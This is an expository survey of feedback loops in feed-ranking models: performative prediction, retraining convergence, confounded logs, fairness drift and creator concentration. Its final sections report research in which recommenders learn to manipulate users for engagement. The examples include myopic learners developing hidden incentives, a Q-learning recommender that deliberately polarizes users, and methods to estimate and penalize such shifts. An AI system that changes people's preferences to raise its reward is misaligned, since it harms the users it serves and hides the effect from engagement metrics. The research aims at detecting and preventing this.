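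The choice of survey question matters as much as the decision to ask one. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers, compares three questions, each put to between 58,000 and 77,000 people across 18 countries. The first is about the viewer's interests, the second about whether the video was worth her time, and the third about how likely she is to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers favor the third because it best predicts whether she returns the next day. In a 14-day test, a ranking that used it improved retention, engagement and content quality.

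Answers to this question and to the one about time well spent correlate at 0.63, so they overlap but are not the same. For example, a student who opens TikTok every night but wishes she didn't could truthfully answer "very likely", and the ranking would count her answer in the video's favor. From this question, the company learns more about users' future behavior, which is what it wants to know, than about whether they are glad of it. Any of these answers could also drift as comments did, once creators learn which videos earn good ratings. A two-week test on part of the users would end before that happened.

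## Retraining on data that the ranking produced

Once creators learn which videos earn good ratings, they change what they make, and engineers train the next model on data that includes ratings of the new videos. The same happens with every signal a feed records, so each model learns partly from the effects of the previous one.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this loop its standard mathematical form. It calls a prediction performative when the prediction influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant will probably default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Parties that turned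 negative after Facebook's 2018 change were pursuing a target, as in Goodhart's law. When drivers follow a navigation app onto the fastest road and jam it, the prediction fails because they acted on it, even though they weren't trying to manipulate anything.

### Stable models and optimal models

Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whatever the model does. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the parameters of the model in use, and D(θ) is the distribution of records that people produce while that model is running. A record z might be a clip together with the time a viewer spent on it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how far the model's prediction missed. A model's average loss on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

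PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and influences the data. A model can therefore be best in two senses. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so engineers who retrain on those data get the same model back.

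Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. In feed terms, let X be +1 for users with a known interest in cooking and −1 for everyone else. The model predicts that a user will watch a cooking clip with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is

½ + μX + εθX.

The number μ is how far each kind of user's probability lies from ½ when the model has no effect, and ε is the strength of the model's effect. (It has nothing to do with the share of random items in the earlier opinion model.) With squared error as the loss, a model trained before any feedback has θ = μ, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = ε = 0.2 this gives:

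| Model | θ | Predicted share of interested users who watch | Actual share | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest risk even though it overestimates how many interested users will watch. Its exaggerated predictions make the two kinds of users behave more differently, and people who nearly always or nearly never watch are easier to predict than people who might do either.

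Engineers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because it requires comparing the model with every other model on the data each would produce. In practice, platforms retrain their models, and if retraining converges, it converges to a stable model.

### When retraining settles

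Perdomo and colleagues study the simplest form of retraining, in which each new model minimizes the loss on data from the last one:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ(t)).

They prove that this sequence converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

If two models differ by one unit in their parameters, their data distributions differ by at most the sensitivity ε. This difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The number γ describes how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

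Suppose a platform expects its users to spend θ hours a day on cooking clips. It shows people more of what it expects them to watch, so they watch 0.3 + 0.5θ hours on average. With squared error, γ = β = 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1, and here ε is 0.5. If each model predicts the last average, the predictions start at 0, move to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, and approach 0.6. The distance to 0.6 halves with each retraining.

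If the average is 0.3 + 1.2θ, the condition fails, and the predictions run 0, 0.3, 0.66, 1.09, 1.61 and keep growing until something outside the formula, such as the length of the day, limits them. A higher prediction can also reduce viewing. If people watched 0.9 − 0.5θ hours because too many cooking clips bored them, the predictions would run 0, 0.9, 0.45, 0.675 and approach 0.6, alternating above and below it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls the first kind of loop self-fulfilling and the second self-negating, and gives hospital examples of both. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, whereas a forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted can lead to follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

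Abrupt responses cause a different problem. Suppose everyone watches a joke if the feed doesn't promote it, and everyone skips it if the feed does. The feed promotes the joke when the model predicts that more than half of viewers will watch. If the first model predicts that nobody will watch, and each later model is trained on the latest log, the predictions alternate forever between nobody and everybody. Every model after the first fits its training log perfectly but is wrong about every viewer once the feed uses it.

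Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way around this. If the platform trains on all past logs instead of the latest one, the predictions in the joke example run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and settle near 0.5. They prove that a platform reaches stability, however people respond, if it picks at random among the successive models of a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. But stability here means only that no other single model would have predicted the resulting data better. In the joke example, a prediction of 0.5 is still off by 0.5 every time.

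The convergence theorem also doesn't directly cover a ranking model such as X's Phoenix, because the theorem requires a loss that curves upward everywhere in the parameters. Phoenix is a large neural network, and the loss of such a network doesn't meet that requirement.

### What an accuracy test records

In the cooking clips example, average viewing is 0.3 + 0.5θ. If individual viewing varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect prediction of the average has a squared error of 0.01, the noise level. Developers can test each new model on held-out records from the old log or on the data that come in after launch.

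| Model | Prediction | Average viewing after launch | Error on the old log | Error after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | – | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.563 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

From the second model on, the error on the held-out test is at the noise level, the lowest possible. The error on the test after launch falls with each model until it also reaches that level. Meanwhile, viewing doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 hours. Neither test shows whether people came to the platform wanting to watch that much or the feed led them to it, because a prediction of 0.6 is correct in both cases.

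*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that, in a simple setting, the sequence of models can reveal how much of average viewing depends on the model. In this setting, a prediction f leads to average viewing of s + b·f, where s is the part that does not depend on the model and b is the strength of the feedback. Dividing a change in the prediction by the change before it gives b. The predictions 0, 0.3 and 0.45 changed by 0.3 and then by 0.15, so b is 0.5, s is 0.3, and the predictions approach s/(1 − b) = 0.6.

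This calculation works only if nothing else is changing. Suppose the feed had no influence, but cooking became fashionable and average viewing rose from 0.3 to 0.45 to 0.525 for that reason. Retraining would produce the same sequence of models. Hardt notes that once outside conditions vary, a single sequence of models is no longer enough to identify the feedback.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both kinds of change into one formula. In round t, a share q(t) of the data comes from a distribution P(t) that the model does not influence:

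D_t(θ) = (1 − q(t))·D(θ) + q(t)·P(t).

Outside data make convergence easier. If half the data come from outside, the slope of the runaway loop falls from 1.2 to 0.6, so retraining would settle down. But the stable model now moves when the outside data change. If the outside average rises by 0.1 in this example, the stable prediction rises by 0.125. Lee and Zrnic add up the extra error the deployed models make compared with the moving stable models. For repeated retraining, the total stays below a multiple of the starting distance plus the distance the stable model travels. Retraining can therefore follow a slow trend, but it may do badly when conditions swing back and forth.

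In all of these formulas, people respond to a new model at once and completely. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic framework has no memory, since people react to every model as if it were the first. Users in the earlier opinion models moved only part of the way with each item. Such gradual change makes the accuracy figures look better without reducing the final effect. Suppose that in each round, cooking viewers cover a fifth of the distance between their present viewing and 0.3 + 0.5θ. If both viewing and the prediction start at 0.3, viewing goes to 0.33, 0.357, 0.381 and again approaches 0.6, but now each model misses by at most 0.03. This adds less than 0.001 to the squared error, so the change would hardly show even in the test after launch.

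The mathematics is also harder when the data depend on earlier models as well as the current one, although Farina and Perdomo's result extends to data that depend on every model the platform has used so far.

### The order of the videos after many rounds

A feed needs the right order more than it needs exact watch times. Hardt argues that retraining can find this order even under strong feedback, if engineers add a penalty κ·f² for large predictions. Each new prediction is then

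f(t+1) = (s + b·f(t))/(1 + κ),

and the sequence converges whenever b lies between −(1 + κ) and 1 + κ. In the runaway example with s = 0.3 and b = 1.2, a penalty of κ = 1.4 brings the prediction to 0.25. People then watch 0.6 hours, so the model is badly wrong about the amount. But if b is the same for every video, the predictions end up in proportion to s, and the videos keep the order they would have without feedback.

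Suppose a documentary has s = 0.3 and b = 0.2, and a prank clip has s = 0.2 and b = 0.6 because it gains more from a prominent position. Without a penalty, the predictions for them settle at 0.375 and 0.5, so the prank ranks first even though fewer people would choose it unprompted. In this example, any penalty above 0.4 makes the documentary rank first.

Hardt calls s the stable signal and suggests that for a video it might represent quality, but the mathematics only requires that s not depend on the model. A false rumor that people would click on wherever they saw it also has a large s, and retraining would preserve its place in the ranking too.

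### Six kinds of feedback loop

Changes in watch time are only one way in which a ranking affects its own training data. Fybish and Susnjak describe six kinds of loop, following a classification by Pagan and colleagues. In a feed they could look like this:

| Loop | What the ranking changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who is in the data | Users with poor recommendations leave |
| Individual | The person | A viewer adopts an opinion the feed keeps showing |
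| Feature | An input to the model | Recommended clips fill the viewing history used for the next ranking |
| Model | Which records exist | The log contains no reactions to posts the feed did not show |
| Outcome | The reaction itself | A clip gets more watch time because it is at the top |
| Adversarial | What people do to influence the model | Creators write angrier posts to reach more readers |

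Several of these loops can run at once, and they need different remedies. For instance, random recommendations would fill gaps in the log but would not stop creators from writing for the metric.

### Users who start to behave alike

These loops can change users' behavior even if their preferences stay the same. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user chose one item they had not chosen before.

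Each user knew, on average, 98 percent of an item's worth to her, but the item's position also influenced her choice. She picked the item with the highest value of P·n^(−0.8), where P is the worth she could see and n is the item's place in the list. An item in tenth place therefore had to look more than six times as valuable as the first item for her to choose it. Her choice was logged as if it reflected only her taste. The data therefore mix what users prefer with what an earlier recommender showed them, which Chaney and colleagues call algorithmic confounding.

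The experiment compared six recommenders. Four used popularity, item content, social connections, and matrix factorization, respectively. Matrix factorization represents users and items as short lists of numbers learned from past choices. The other two were for comparison: one recommended items at random, and the "ideal" one had every item's true value to every user. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they started training after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90.

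Chaney and colleagues measured similarity by pairing each user with the user most like her, according to the recommender, and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. Two users with ten items each and four in common score 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers looked at how far each score differed from its value under the ideal recommender.

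When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more similar than their tastes warranted. This effect grew with the number of retraining cycles, without a matching gain in utility. Among randomly paired users, popularity ranking increased similarity the most and content filtering the least. Users who became more like their nearest neighbor tended to have lower utility, so the harm was uneven across users.

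Despite the paper's title, users on average saw no gains, and the losses fell on particular users. The link between similarity and low utility is also a correlation, and people with unusual tastes may be hard to serve for other reasons. Still, the experiment isolates the cause of the extra similarity well. Users' preferences stayed fixed, so all of it came from what the recommenders showed and what they learned from the resulting choices. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommender systems, includes a version of the experiment with both training schedules.

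Confounded logs also distort comparisons between models. According to Chaney and colleagues, a held-out test favors models that resemble the one that produced the data. They warn that many researchers test new methods on ratings from MovieLens, a film site that recommends films based on the choices of similar users. Methods of the same type will probably score too high on these data. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues weighted the records to correct for the recommender's influence, which raised utility and reduced excess similarity. They advise platforms to log what the recommender was doing along with what users did.

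### A few creators get most of the views

Chaney and colleagues also measured how evenly users' choices were spread across items. Matrix factorization and content filtering made users about equally similar, but matrix factorization concentrated their choices on fewer items. This concentration determines which creators have an audience.

Better prediction does not stop a ranking from concentrating views. For example, ten creators might have clips that appeal to viewers with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, and so on down to 0.41. Suppose the model predicts these probabilities exactly and each visitor sees one clip. Sorting by score then gives every view to the first creator, whose clips are only one percentage point more likely to appeal than the next creator's. If views were proportional to appeal, she would get 11 percent of them.

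Retraining can turn luck into a lasting advantage. For example, two creators might be equally good, with half of all viewers enjoying a clip by either. The platform shows each to ten people. One gets six clicks and the other four, so the model estimates their appeal at 0.6 and 0.4 and from then on shows only the first. The first creator's estimate falls toward the true value of 0.5 as data accumulate, but the second's stays at 0.4 because nobody sees her clips. After 10,000 further views, an accuracy test on the log would find almost nothing wrong, since only ten records concern the second creator.

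The platform can correct this by occasionally showing the second creator. Without such exploration, early reactions are very valuable. De Pasquale and colleagues say this helps explain why people pay click farms to fake them. The loop can also change the creators. Those with an audience get the support and practice to improve, so a lucky lead may become a real difference in quality.

### Fairness after launch

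Exposure measures would reveal both of these concentrations, but a fairness measure taken at one moment can miss effects that grow over time. In the earlier example of two groups with 495 and 505 users, a constant gap in treatment can have a growing effect.

There, 40 percent of the smaller group and 50 percent of the larger one got a recommendation in each round, and newcomers replaced everyone else in proportion to the groups' sizes. If s is the smaller group's share of users, its expected share in the next round is

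0.4s + s·(0.6s + 0.5(1 − s)) = 0.9s + 0.1s².

The first term counts the members who stay, and the second counts the newcomers who join them. The share falls from 49.5 to about 26 percent in the first ten rounds and keeps shrinking toward zero. A fairness test that compared recommendation rates would show the same gap of ten percentage points every time. The overall rate would improve from 45.1 to 47.4 percent because the people the platform served worst leave.

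The test identifies the cause in this case, and equal rates would stop the decline on average. But the test doesn't measure the consequences of a gap in rates. If newcomers split evenly between the groups regardless of the groups' current sizes, the same gap would leave the smaller group at about 45 percent of users, a minor change.

A model can also pass a fairness test in training and fail it after launch. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that this can happen even when the population stays the same. Many fairness measures depend on observed outcomes, and a model that guides decisions changes those outcomes.

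An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. In data from a chronological feed, 50 of 100 posts by small accounts become hits, as do 50 of 100 posts by large accounts. A new model picks 40 of the 50 hits in each group for promotion, or 80 percent. After launch, unpromoted posts by large accounts still reach their many followers, but unpromoted posts by small accounts go unseen. Large accounts still have 50 hits, while small accounts have only the 40 that were promoted. The model now finds 100 percent of the hits by small accounts and 80 percent of those by large ones. By this measure it appears to favor small accounts, although they have lost ten hits and large accounts none.

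Mishler and Dalmasso prefer counterfactual criteria, which concern what would happen under a given decision. Among posts that would be hits if promoted, the model picks 80 percent in each group before and after launch, so this measure does not drift. But it does not reveal the ten lost hits either. Comparing each post's success with and without promotion does reveal them. Half of the posts by small accounts succeed only if the feed promotes them, while promotion makes no difference to whether posts by large accounts succeed.

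*COPF* (Li and Zou, 2026) applies this kind of comparison to suggestions of whom to follow. A platform cannot observe the same suggestion both shown and withheld, so the system shows some candidates at random and records each candidate's chance of appearing. In the simplest version of this approach, a link that forms after a suggestion with a 10 percent chance of appearing gets a weight of ten, because it also represents nine similar cases in which the candidate was not shown. These estimates can be very noisy when some candidates are rarely shown. With 100 candidates, ten places and 5 percent random exploration, a candidate is guaranteed only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing, so one link might get a weight of 200. Li and Zou reduce the noise by combining the weights with predicted outcomes.

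In tests on two recorded streams of network links and one artificial stream, the system reduced the worst spikes in disparity between groups, with a modest loss of ranking quality. The tests replayed links from the data and counted a link only if the system had suggested it, so they show that the method can track disparities, but not how real users would respond to it.

### Does fairness pay over time?

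De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a platform that pursues fairness over time can improve overall performance. Their argument combines two claims, and the evidence for them differs.

The more modest claim is that a platform can show visitors more valuable posts if it has to meet its fairness targets only over a longer period. Suppose political and sports posts must each get at least 40 percent of the views. On Monday a political post is worth 0.8 to the average visitor and a sports post 0.3, and on Tuesday the values are reversed. A platform that meets the rule every day can provide an average value of at most 0.6 per view. If it shows only politics on Monday and only sports on Tuesday, the average rises to 0.8, and each topic still gets half of the views over the two days.

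A simple controller can keep such a target on track using negative feedback, as a thermostat does. It adds a bonus to the scores of any group that has fallen behind schedule, in proportion to the shortfall. For example, a group that should get 30 views in ten rounds should have 12 after four. If it has only eight, it is four views short, and with a gain of 0.05 its posts receive a bonus of 0.2.

The stronger claim is that fairness can raise total utility above what the platform would get without it. In the earlier example with three creators, the second creator left because she reached only the ten users who liked her best. To keep her, the platform must show her work to some users in the second group of 100, who value it at 0.4 instead of 0.9. If she stays whenever she gets at least 10 percent of the views, the totals are:

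| Situation | Total utility per round | Utility for each of the ten users |
|---|---|---|
| Every user gets the best match, before she leaves | 189.0 | 0.9 |
| After she has left | 182.0 | 0.2 |
| The platform gives her 21 of the 210 views | 183.5 | 0.9 |
| Every creator gets at least 21 views | 164.6 | 0.9 |

Keeping her helps the ten users a great deal but raises the long-run total by only 1.5, less than one percent. Even this gain depends on a sharp threshold, whereas under the model's actual rule a creator with exactly 10 percent of the views stays only half the time. To make her 99 percent likely to stay, the platform must give her about 31 views, which lowers the total to about 179, less than it would get after letting her go.

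If the small group had 15 users instead of ten, keeping her at the same 99 percent would sacrifice about 8 units of utility and save 10.5. Fairness can therefore raise total utility when the users who would lose a creator would lose more than everyone else gives up to keep her. Total utility may also be the wrong standard, since someone who cares about minorities might accept a small overall loss for the sake of the ten users.

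Guaranteeing every creator the same minimum number of views also supports the third creator, whose work hardly anyone values, and this accounts for most of the loss in the table's last row. De Pasquale and colleagues compare this equal minimum with one that depends on the total value users place on a creator's work. Under this alternative, at a level of 0.4, the second creator would be entitled to about 24 views and the third to less than one. They would still sometimes keep the equal minimum, because the third creator might be the only source of some political viewpoint. They also cite research on hiring, lending and education in which fairness constraints helped, harmed or did not affect the groups they were meant to protect, depending on how people responded.

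### When a component-level test is enough

Perdomo and colleagues point out that if the data do not depend on the model, the stable model, the optimal model and the ordinary best fit are the same. A held-out test is then a sound way to choose between models, provided its data match the conditions in which the model will run. Weather forecasting comes close to this case, since tomorrow's rain does not depend on today's forecast.

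When feedback is weak, such a test still gives nearly the right answer. In the linear example, retraining multiplies the original behavior by 1/(1 − b), where b is the feedback strength. If the original behavior is 0.3 hours of viewing, retraining raises it to about 0.32 hours when b is 0.05, 0.6 hours when b is 0.5, and 3 hours when b is 0.9. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable loss, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε.

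Component-level tests also suit narrower questions about how a model performs now, even when feedback is strong. They can show that a software change has broken predictions for one language, or that a group of creators is getting very little exposure. They are less useful for choosing between very different models, because testing on logged data favors the model most similar to the one that produced the log.

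A platform has to estimate b to know which case applies to its feed. It can't do this from a log of a single model, because everyone in the log was responding to the same model. It has to vary the ranking on purpose and follow people for long enough to see them change. In the example with memory, a platform that kept its prediction at 0.3 would see viewing rise from 0.3 to 0.33 in the first round and eventually to 0.45, so a test that ended after one round would measure only a fifth of the effect.

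## When a ranking model gains by changing its users

A platform that deliberately varied its ranking could learn how strongly the feed changes people, and could then try to avoid changing them. A ranking model trained for long-run engagement might instead use the same information to change users. If some interests are easier to serve than others, the model can get more engagement by moving users towards them.

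Suppose a feed shows a woman two posts, one after the other. The first can be a local news report, which she would click with probability 0.5, or a clip about a feud between two singers, which she would click with probability 0.3. The report doesn't change her interests. The clip makes her curious about the feud, even if she only reads the caption, and she would then click a follow-up with probability 0.8.

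| First post | Chance of a click now | Best chance with the second post | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feud clip | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A model that maximizes the next click starts with the report. A model that maximizes clicks over both posts starts with the clip, which she wants less, because it makes her easier to satisfy afterwards. Long-horizon models usually give later rewards less weight and maximize the expected value of

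R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The clip wins if 0.3 + 0.8γ is larger than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which means a γ above two thirds. At γ = 0 the model is myopic and counts only the next reaction.

This calculation does not account for whether she is worse off. The less welcome first post could also be a dull Spanish lesson that helps her understand films she will love.

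In the notation of the first section, a myopic model needs only g, the function for a user's reactions. A long-horizon model also depends on f, the function for how she changes, but it does not need an explicit formula for f. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), estimates only the total reward that will follow each action in each state. The feud clip would get a higher estimate than the report, but an engineer who looked at the two estimates could not tell that the difference came from a preference shift, a change the recommendations caused in what the user wants.

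### Myopic models that learn to invest

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that setting γ to zero can fail as a safeguard. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present whenever some behavior would improve a model's performance, and hidden if the model behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Myopic training, which sets γ to zero, is supposed to hide the incentive to change users.

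They test this with a tiny game in which a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round, much as showing the feud clip loses clicks now and gains them later. A learner with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, and ordinary learners almost always did.

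The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly varies their settings. Each learner was still myopic, but many populations came to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent replacement. A learner that had cooperated earlier was now getting the benefit, so it scored well and the method copied it. A similar test gave the same result with a prediction task in which predicting one number badly made another easier to predict in the next round.

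Even without a population, Q-learning with γ = 0 failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time as if it were planning ahead, which it never does. This happens because its successive moves are correlated. While the learner mostly cooperates, it earns 0.5 on the rare occasions it tries defecting, so its estimate of the value of defecting slowly rises. Once it switches, it defects round after round, earns −0.5 each time, and soon switches back.

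In a third experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back less often when the top article did not match their interests. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, typically leaving only one type after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with less than 60 percent accuracy, the method caused less change than ordinary training, so only fairly accurate recommenders responded to the incentive to change users. The researchers built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so it shows that the training method can increase them, but not that real users change this way.

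Something similar could happen when a company tests several next-click models for months and launches the one with the best retention. If a model changes its users in the first weeks, the later effects count toward its retention. Choosing among a handful of candidates is much weaker selection than the simulations used, but it means that examining the training objective alone cannot rule out an incentive to change users.

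As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefits its successor. This largely restored defection in the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that are designed to look ahead. In their opening example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their logs are identical, but an article on federal politics is a better recommendation for Alice than for Bob. A causal model of the feed therefore needs a variable θ for the interests that the log does not show.

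Once θ is in the model, a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways. It can earn a click directly, or it can change θ and so raise the chance of later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans base two definitions on the second route:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can influence θ and some such influence would increase its expected reward.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

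The second definition distinguishes a recommender that changes people by accident from one whose choices depend on being able to change them. It does not distinguish harm from benefit, since a feed that offered the Spanish lesson for the sake of the films would also count as tampering. The definition is also hard to apply outside a simulation, because nobody can train a model on people whom recommendations do not affect.

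In the simulation, a Q-learning recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The training population has five types of user, from strong left to strong right. A "strong left" user initially has a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 probability of clicking on any other. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

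The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. In the first quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles to identify their type. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom it could not polarize, what they already liked. The strategy also appeared with user types that were not in the training population.

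If each right-wing article raised the strong left user's probability of clicking a left-wing article by a fifth (an invented figure), four of them would take it from 0.4 to the limit. Showing four right-wing articles and then 26 left-wing ones would then get about 19.9 clicks, compared with 12 for showing 30 left-wing articles.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then only from the source with the best record. It earned a similar reward, and they take this as a sign that a platform could do nearly as well without tampering. But about three of the ten random articles come from the opposing side, and with the invented number above, three are enough to raise 0.4 to 0.69. Much of the crude policy's reward may therefore come from polarization that it caused by accident.

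The simulation also assumes that opposing articles harden people's views. Whether they do is an open question, one of two about users whose answers determined which way a feed moved them in the opinion models. If opposing articles softened partisan views instead, the second phase would lose clicks and the recommender would gain nothing by learning it.

One possible fix is to reward the recommender for the clicks it would have earned if the user's preferences had stayed as they were at the start, so that it gains nothing by changing them. But if she became interested in politics through her job, the feed would keep ranking posts as if she were not. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead suggest combining several models. The one that represents the user would optimize only for short-term results, and only those that represent other parties, such as creators, would optimize for the long term. This may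 still leave an incentive to change users, because a model that maximizes a creator's future audience does better when users come to prefer that creator.

### Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

In both of these studies, the researchers wrote the rule for how users change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to learn the rule from data, so that a platform could check a new ranking policy before launching it. Let p(t) be a user's preferences at step t and q(t) the item she chooses, both as lists of numbers, so that q(t)·p(t) measures how well they match. The method has four steps:

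1. **Learn how users change.** The logs contain the lists users saw and the items they chose, but not their preferences. A neural network therefore estimates each user's next preferences, and an assumed choice rule turns these into a predicted choice. Training improves the network until its predictions fit the choices that users made.
2. **Simulate the new policy.** The new policy produces a list, the network produces a choice, and both become part of the user's history. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures.
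3. **Compare the result with "safe shifts".** These are changes in preferences that the designers are willing to trust. One candidate is no change at all, and the other is the change that would occur if the feed showed random items.
4. **Penalize the distance.** The new policy is then trained again, with a reward for staying close to the safe shifts.

The distance in the third step is

D = Σₜ E[q(t)·p(t) − q(t)·p_safe(t)].

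The distance measures how much less the chosen items would have appealed to the user if her preferences had changed only in the trusted way. Suppose preferences and items are directions on a circle, and a feed has moved a user's preferences from 130 to 80 degrees. An item at 80 degrees now matches them perfectly and has a value of 1, but under her old preferences its value would have been cos 50°, or 0.64. The item therefore adds 0.36 to the distance. If the feed had moved her preferences to 270 degrees and shown her an item there, that item would have added 1.77.

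Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The users' preferences started near 130 degrees on the circle, and users tended to adopt preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. Users chose more predictably in two other regions of the circle, so a long-horizon policy could gain by moving them there. The table shows how well the chosen items matched three sets of preferences, added up over each user's session.

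| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy earned 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one by recommending items that would have been worth nothing to users as they were at the start. An engagement log contains only the first column, where this policy looks best. The myopic policy moved users in the same direction, though less far, so a short horizon removes the reward for changing users but doesn't prevent the change.

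The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by 30 percent, to below the level of the myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues understate this drop when they describe engagement as slightly lower. Lighter penalties might reduce engagement less, since this test gave all three columns equal weight.

The penalty also worked when the policy learned from the network's simulated users, as it would have to on a real platform. The network ranked the policies correctly, but it overestimated how well the unpenalized long-horizon policy, the most important one to detect, matched users' initial preferences. Its estimate was 1.28, while the true value was −0.08.

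The training data came from a mixture of earlier policies. This matters because a model's influence cannot be determined from a log of that model alone, and real logs may be less varied. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon policy would manipulate users, and that real preferences depend on beliefs about the world as well as on the supply of content. They also had to assume a rule for how users choose, but their estimates remained good when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong.

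### Keeping preferences still

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make stability itself the goal. In their model, people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. After item q, the new preferences point in the direction of

p(t) + η·(p(t)·q)·q,

where η is the user's sensitivity. If the feed keeps showing one item that she likes even slightly, her preferences converge to it. For example, a user whose preferences are 60 degrees away from an item gives it a rating of 0.5. With η = 0.1, after seeing it 20 times she is only 14 degrees away and rates it 0.97.

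If she dislikes the item at first, repetition instead drives her rating down towards −1. High ratings are therefore weak evidence of a good recommender in this model, because repeatedly recommending any item a user likes even slightly at first will eventually produce them. If every user gets the available item closest to their tastes, people with slightly different tastes end up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". It can occur without polarization, since groups with very different tastes may not move further apart while the differences within each group disappear.

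They propose to reward the recommender for p(t)·p(0), the similarity between a user's present and initial preferences. Always showing the closest item fails by this standard unless the item matches her exactly, because it pulls her towards itself. Mixing items on different sides of her taste can work. Suppose two items lie 30 degrees to the left and right of her preferences and the feed picks one at random each time. On average, they reinforce her original direction with a weight of cos² 30° = 0.75 and the sideways direction with a weight of 0.25, so she stays roughly where she is. If the items lie 60 degrees away on either side, the weights are reversed and she drifts off to one side. (In general, p(0) must be the dominant eigenvector of the average of the matrices qqᵀ.)

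The first case yields a lower rating, about 0.87, than repeating a single item, which would eventually reach 1. The proof that her preferences settle also requires her sensitivity to decline over time, since otherwise each new item would keep shifting them slightly.

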